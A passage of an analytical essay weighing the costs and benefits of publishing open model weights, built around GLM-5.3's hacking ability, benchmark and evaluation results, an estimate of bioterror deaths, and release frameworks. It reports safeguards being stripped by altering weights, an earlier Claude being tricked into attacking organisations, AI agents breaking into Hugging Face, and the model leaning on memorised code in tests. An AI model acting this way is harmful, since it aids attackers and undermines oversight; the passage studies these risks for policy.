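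| Criminals, fraud and extortion | 10,000 | 5% | 5 | 2 | −$4,000 | −$20 million |
| Violent groups, mass-casualty attack | 100 | 2% | 5 | 2 | −$4 million | −$80 million |

About 12,500 actors use the model in this example, and 96% of them are firms, researchers or defenders. Without the two violent groups, the release is worth $60 million, or about $4,800 per user. Including them lowers the total to −$20 million.

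The $4 million figure is an expected cost. Each point that a violent group holds for a month raises the chance of a $4 billion attack by 0.1 percentage points. Two groups with 5 points each for two months hold 20 point-months between them, so the release adds a 2% chance of an attack. In 98 cases out of 100 there is no attack, and anyone looking back would conclude that the release had done $60 million worth of good.

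The verdict reverses if 1% of the violent groups use the model instead of 2%, because their expected harm falls to $40 million and the total becomes +$20 million. The break-even point is 1.5%. The verdict would also reverse if the firms' benefit were more than a third larger, but a developer can estimate that benefit from prices and usage. Nobody knows to within a factor of ten how many violent groups would use a model or how likely they would be to succeed. If 0.2% of them use it, the total is +$52 million, and if 20% do, it is −$740 million.

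Doubling the replacement time for every class doubles the total to −$40 million and cannot change its sign. Replacement time affects the verdict only if it differs between classes. It would differ if a closed developer launched an equally good and equally cheap model after one month. The firms could switch to that model, so their gain from the release would end a month early, but the violent groups' gain would continue because the closed developer would turn them away. The total would then fall to −$50 million.

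The sum also treats the classes as independent, but they affect one another. A volunteer who uses the model to fix a flaw in common software makes that flaw less useful to every criminal. But a professional team can strip a model's safeguards and publish the result, making it more likely that less skilled people use it for harm. Finally, adding dollars assumes that savings at many firms can make up for deaths, which some people reject whatever the numbers.

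### What GLM-5.3 offered

When Z.AI announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026, it said it would publish the weights in about two weeks, after completing security assessments and strengthening the model's safeguards (Baptista and Chen, Reuters, 14 August 2026). Security partners tested the model first, and subscribers and API customers could use it before the weights came out. The weights were on Hugging Face by early September. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told Reuters that, to his knowledge, no Chinese laboratory had publicly cited safety as a reason to delay releasing weights before.

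Z.AI published these results for its new model, its previous one, Kimi K3 and a leading Anthropic model.

| Test | GLM-5.3 | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Anthropic's model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym: finding and confirming known flaws | 84.5% | 77.2% | 80.0% | 83.8% |
| ExploitBench: turning flaws into working attacks | 54.4% | 24.4% | 32.2% | 78.0% |
| ExploitGym: attack tasks solved in two hours | 105 | 29 | 36 | 181 |
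| ExploitGym: attack tasks solved in six hours | 130 | 39 | 70 | 247 |

Baptista and Chen label the last column Claude Mythos 5, while Z.AI's model card for *GLM-5.3* labels it Fable 5. The difference matters because only vetted organisations can use Mythos 5, but anyone outside the countries Anthropic excludes can buy Fable 5.

For someone who relies on open weights, comparing GLM-5.3 with Kimi K3 is more informative than comparing it with the Anthropic model, as most press coverage did. GLM-5.3 was 4.5 points better than Kimi K3 at finding flaws and 22 points better at exploiting them. The larger gain was therefore in the skill that attackers need, although defenders also build exploits to check whether a flaw is serious.

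Z.AI ran these tests itself, but outside evaluations broadly support its results. The ExploitBench scores it reports for Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 match those the British and American government institutes had published in July. On 17 September CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model yet released and placed it about four months behind the American frontier.

On 29 September, Anthropic published its own evaluation, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), which concludes that the model's weak safeguards significantly increase what malicious actors can do. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) summarises the tests. GLM-5.3 produced complete ExploitBench attacks in 50 of 410 attempts, against 56 for Claude Mythos Preview, the restricted model Anthropic announced in April.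 On an internal test of 100 tasks, GLM-5.3 fully succeeded on 4%, while GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded on none. Mythos Preview scored 6%, and Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored zero, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*.

Anthropic's staff also worked with the model on software in isolated environments. In one session, with less than an hour of a researcher's attention over a day, the model found unknown flaws in a browser and combined them into a working attack. In another, the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash combined two published flaws after eight hours of work and 20 minutes of human attention. The session cost $20.40 on Z.AI's own service, where the company can close an account. Someone who wanted privacy could rent a server at $72 an hour, and eight hours would cost $576 if the server ran the model as fast as Z.AI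 does.

Tom's Hardware objects that running an altered GLM-5.3 at a workable speed takes enormous computing power. That would matter to an individual with a home computer, but a single rented server can run the full model. The site's point about Anthropic's motive is stronger, since the company sells models that compete with GLM-5.3, was preparing to sell shares to the public, and released new models days after Dario Amodei had called for a slower pace.

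The safeguard results are the least surprising part of the report. Fasano and colleagues got the model to cooperate with harmful requests in 64% to 100% of simulated cases, depending on the method. After they altered the weights, its refusals fell from over 90% to about 3% or less on two of three sets of harmful requests, while its general scientific ability was broadly unchanged. Other developers had published altered versions within days of the launch. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking as U.S. AI* reported that Z.AI had acknowledged it could not control the model once the weights were public. The extra safeguards Z.AI built in August were therefore temporary protection. The lasting effect of the delay was that security partners could work with the model before anyone could download it.

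Later testing by Irregular, a company that evaluates AI systems' hacking skills, gave mixed evidence. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that the model refused none of 13 simulated attacks and completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. In a separate exercise, Irregular had the model look for flaws planted in open-source code. Code the model had memorised contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that the researchers examined.

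Memory of this kind could also inflate CyberGym scores, since that test uses known flaws. Z.AI removed the projects' version histories and restricted internet access, but neither step removes what a model learned in training, so the 4.5-point gain in finding flaws is uncertain. Anthropic's sessions are better evidence that the model can find new flaws, though experts ran them.

### What each class gained from the release

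Anthropic and OpenAI gained no capability, since both had stronger models. States and companies with a lot of computing power but no stronger model of their own also gained less than the scores imply. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter, Z.AI got the whole improvement from further training of GLM-5.2, whose weights were already public. An actor with enough chips, staff and training tasks could have done the same, so the release saved it that work.

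Firms gained mainly in coding, and the size of the gain depended on their hardware. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a combined score for economically useful tasks, GLM-5.3 scored 60 in August, level with Kimi K3 and 7 points above GLM-5.2. A firm already running Kimi K3 gained almost nothing in general ability, though GLM-5.3 cost 19% less per task. A firm with one H200 server could not run Kimi K3. Its best open alternative was GLM-5.2, so it gained the full 7 points without buying more chips. Customers of Claude Opus 5, which scored 63, could switch to GLM-5.3 and give up 3 points for a 71% lower price.

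The coding gains have some outside support. KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* reports that GLM-5.3 ranked second to Claude Fable 5 on FrontierSWE, a test of difficult software projects, where GLM-5.2 ranked fifth.

Defenders without access to a restricted closed model gained a stronger tool. Z.AI presented the release as an answer to Anthropic's Project Glasswing and argued that small security teams and open-source developers should not depend on a few closed providers. It claimed its models had found over 2,400 security flaws, more than 1,000 of them high-severity or critical. It also offered to scan open-source projects for free.

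Most of that work did not require publishing the weights. Z.AI announced the 2,400 flaws on 14 August, before it had published the new model's weights, and it could scan projects for volunteers through its own service. Anthropic's partners found more than 10,000 flaws with a model that nobody could download. The weights help defenders who are not allowed to send their code to an outsider, are refused by closed providers, or need to alter the model. Hugging Face was one of these defenders in July, but it already had GLM-5.2.

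Hostile small groups probably gained the most per person, because closed models restrict exploit building and no earlier open model was nearly as good at it. An attacker who can build a working exploit with GLM-5.3 but could not with Kimi K3 has gained a new ability, and the 22-point difference understates its value. But results from researchers at Anthropic may not apply to typical criminals, and no published test shows what a beginner could do with the model.

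The number of hostile users is also unknown. Z.AI's Hugging Face page counted 410,074 downloads in about a month, but that figure includes automated copies and does not record why anyone downloaded the weights. All the published tests are simulations, so they cannot show how often anyone has attacked a real target with GLM-5.3. Axios mentions that an automated attack on Taiwan's government used open-source AI agents, but the attack happened before the weights were public.

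With these gaps, nobody can fill in the table for GLM-5.3, but the evidence establishes that the uplift for attackers was well above zero. Anyone defending the release therefore has to show that few attackers can use the model, that they would soon have had an equal one anyway, or that the benefits to firms and defenders are larger.

### The dispute over open weights in 2026

People debating open models in the summer of 2026 mostly agreed that the models carry both risks and benefits, but they disagreed about which class of actor matters most.

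The letter that more than 70 companies signed in July gives most weight to firms and defenders. The signatories accept that open weights have "real and distinct risks" but urge policymakers not to prohibit them, CBS News reports. They argue that openness lets more people find and repair flaws. That argument holds only if defenders gain more from a release than attackers do, or act on it sooner. This is plausible for software with an active maintainer, since one repair protects everyone who installs it. But anyone's access to the model does little to protect a hospital that installs updates a year late.

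Nvidia signed the letter and, on 27 July, announced an alliance of companies to promote open and secure AI. It has the broadest interest in the benefits to firms and states without frontier compute, since they need chips to run the models they download. Nvidia therefore profits from widespread use whether or not defenders gain more than attackers, though this doesn't make the argument wrong.

Amodei disputed the letter's claim about safeguards, and Anthropic has since argued for controls on only the most capable models. It wants governments to run independent safety tests on sufficiently capable models, including successors to GLM-5.3, and developers to add safeguards for advanced cyber skills. This position gives most weight to hostile actors whom closed providers can refuse to serve.

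How much open weights add for an attacker depends on how well closed safeguards work. Anthropic found that the methods that defeated GLM-5.3's safeguards failed against its own protected models. But in 2025 the GTG-1002 hackers tricked an earlier Claude model into attacking real organisations. If skilled attackers can still do that, open weights add less for them, and closed safeguards mainly protect against people without the skill or patience to deceive a provider.

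Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, also emphasized the risk from attackers. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that on 17 August he linked to the GLM-5.3 launch and warned that open models able to hack almost as well as the best closed ones would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". Weeks earlier, agents running on OpenAI's own closed models had broken into Hugging Face, causing the kind of damage he warned about. That incident is evidence that strong cyber skills are dangerous, but not that publishing weights is harmless.

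The DeepLearning.AI newsletter, which welcomed the release, suggested that the alarm might exceed the threat because Kimi K3 had never achieved arbitrary code execution in the July tests. Anthropic's results for GLM-5.3, published weeks later, greatly weakened that argument.

Others defend open weights as a check on concentrated power. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Concordia AI and Z.AI write that published weights spread the ability to develop, evaluate, govern and benefit from AI beyond a few powerful countries and laboratories. This argument applies most to states and firms without frontier compute, but also to people who never run a model and are still subject to whoever controls the strongest ones. The table has no row for this benefit because it depends on how capability is distributed across all the classes.

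It is less clear how much a weaker open model limits the owner of a stronger closed one. GLM-5.2 would have let a foreign bank keep working if Washington had cut off every American model in June, but it would not have given a small country any influence over what OpenAI or Anthropic built next. Protection against domination would need open models much closer to the frontier, and those are also the most useful to attackers. The best open models also come from a few Chinese companies under one government, so the decision to publish stays concentrated even when the weights are widely available.

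### Greenblatt's estimate of deaths from bioterrorism

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, tried to quantify the worst row in 2025, soon after Anthropic said it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 could significantly help people with basic technical training make biological or similar weapons. He estimated that if developers published the weights of models that really could do this, about 100,000 more people would die each year in expectation than if nobody published such models and closed models had strong safeguards.

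Most of the expected deaths come from a small chance of a very large pandemic. Greenblatt puts the deaths from Covid-19 at around 30 million and thinks open models of this kind would raise the yearly chance of a comparable pandemic by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points. An increase of 0.1 points gives 30,000 expected deaths a year. The total would reach 100,000 if the increase were about 0.33 points, or if some of the pandemics were much worse than Covid-19, as he expects some would be.

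The estimate depends most on how many at least slightly competent people want to cause a pandemic. Greenblatt says this number is very uncertain and that one widely reported attempt could inspire others, as mass shootings do. One reader objected that terrorists rarely choose the methods that would kill the most people, even when those methods are cheap. Greenblatt agrees that this lowers the risk substantially, but thinks a few attempts would justify a probability as low as his. Another reader thought 0.1% was too low.

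At a value of $1 million to $10 million per life, 100,000 deaths a year cost $100 billion to $1 trillion. Greenblatt doubts that the ordinary economic benefits of publishing the weights could match this, because they would have to add 0.1% to 1% to economic output compared with selling the same model as a hosted service.

He nevertheless concludes that publishing such models is probably beneficial on balance, because he also counts the people who would die if humans lost control of far more powerful AI, a class the earlier table left out. He puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30% and the expected share of people killed, from takeover and other causes, at perhaps 20%. Open weights might lower that risk because outside researchers can retrain a model, study one that doesn't refuse requests, and examine its internal workings. Open models also make the public more aware of what AI can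 do.

Greenblatt's conclusion depends on the size of that stake. In a world of 8 billion people, 20% is 1.6 billion expected deaths, so a year of open releases would make up for 100,000 deaths if it reduced that total by one part in 16,000. If the expected share were 0.2%, the reduction would have to be one part in 160, a hundred times as large. Someone who thinks companies and governments will handle powerful AI reasonably well should therefore reject Greenblatt's conclusion even if they accept his estimate of the harm, as he says himself.

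When Greenblatt published his argument, a reader objected that safety researchers had hardly used the full DeepSeek R1 and V3 models and mostly worked with much smaller ones. If so, developers could publish small models and keep the largest closed, and researchers would lose little. Small models develop dangerous biological skills later than large ones, and developers can remove virology from their training data with less harm to customers. Greenblatt replied that he expected large models to become more useful for research as the tools improved. He acknowledges that better access to closed models for outside researchers would also reduce the benefit of open release to safety research.

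The estimate assumes that such models stay available for a whole year, so it cannot be attributed to one release. If another developer would have published an equal model two months later, one release would account for about 17,000 of the 100,000 deaths. The estimate also applies only to models that pass the threshold of significant help, and no laboratory trial as large as the one with 153 novices has tested whether 2026 models do.

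Greenblatt does not campaign for such releases. He calls the deaths a "large tax in blood" in exchange for an uncertain reduction in a later risk. He thinks a company would be acting aggressively if it made this choice alone, and that a legitimate and impartial body, such as an informed citizens' assembly, would have more right to make it. He also thinks releases would probably become harmful once models can speed up AI research by about half, copy themselves and survive without human help, or help to invent new biological weapons. Until then, he wants developers to filter virology out of the training data, test for dangerous skills and press for checks on orders of synthetic DNA.

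### Rules for deciding when to release

A developer cannot estimate every row for each new model, so safety policies use simpler rules. Concordia AI and Z.AI propose three zones in their framework.

| Zone | Condition | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Risk is broadly acceptable for the model and for altered versions of it | Publish the weights, with documentation and monitoring |
| Yellow | Risk is tolerable only with safeguards by the developer and by hosting platforms | Release in stages or to approved users, or host the model while deciding |
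| Red | The model crosses a danger line in a field such as hacking or biology | Suspend the release and reassess |

They cite GLM-5.3 as an example of staged release because security partners tested it first, then more users got access, and Z.AI published the weights last. But the framework reserves full publication for models whose altered versions are also acceptably safe. Staging gives a developer time to check whether those versions are safe, but it doesn't make them safe. Anthropic's tests showed that an altered GLM-5.3 kept its abilities and lost nearly all its refusals, so publishing the weights was sound only if an unrestricted GLM-5.3 was acceptable.

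To place a model, the framework recommends weighing four things together: the setting in which people use it, who might misuse it, what it can do, and how well society can withstand the harm. It also sets two rules that bear directly on the classes. One scales scrutiny to the distance between the release and the closed frontier. The other lowers the danger threshold for open models, because their developers cannot monitor or block users.

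The distance rule can go wrong because its result depends on which model is used for comparison. GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos Preview, with 50 complete attacks to 56, so by that comparison it would need the framework's standard evaluations for frontier models. But on ExploitBench it was nearly 24 points behind the newer Anthropic model in Z.AI's own table, which could qualify it for lighter checks. A criminal who had been using Kimi K3 gained 22 points whichever comparison was used.

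The rule also becomes more lenient whenever closed developers pull ahead. If Anthropic announced a restricted model tomorrow that scored 95, the next open release would look safer, although no hostile small group could use Anthropic's model. Closed models restricted to vetted customers belong only in the baseline for those customers.

There is still a reasonable case for using the distance behind the frontier. When a model is released four months behind, some defenders have already had four months to search their systems for flaws with a better model, so each point of uplift for attackers may do less damage. AISI sees this lag as a head start for defenders. In the formula, a longer lag reduces the harm per point-month but not the uplift. The argument is also much stronger for software, where a repair can reach millions of computers, than for biology, where four months of access to a better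 chatbot does not produce a vaccine.

The lower threshold avoids this mistake because it does not depend on what closed models can do. A developer estimates what a well-resourced actor could get out of the weights and compares that with a fixed limit, which even a model far behind the frontier can exceed. But a fixed limit also ignores alternatives. If Kimi K3 already exceeded the limit, an equally capable model from another developer would fail too, even though it would give attackers almost nothing new.

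Comparing a release with the best open model that each class can already run would address both problems. By that test, GLM-5.3 needed little extra scrutiny as a general assistant, because it only matched Kimi K3, but it needed a great deal as a tool for building exploits. Z.AI could then have considered withholding only that skill. Axios reports that Z.AI trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments, and Z.AI says the model's cyber skills grew faster than expected. A version with less of that practice might still have given firms most of the coding gains, although the two skills overlap and nobody has published a comparison.

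Small increases above the floor add up, so this test also needs a fixed limit. Concordia AI and Z.AI recommend that developers periodically review whether the accumulated gains have changed the threshold for release. Under their framework, the developer that wants to publish a model also judges which zone applies, and Z.AI was in that position with GLM-5.3.
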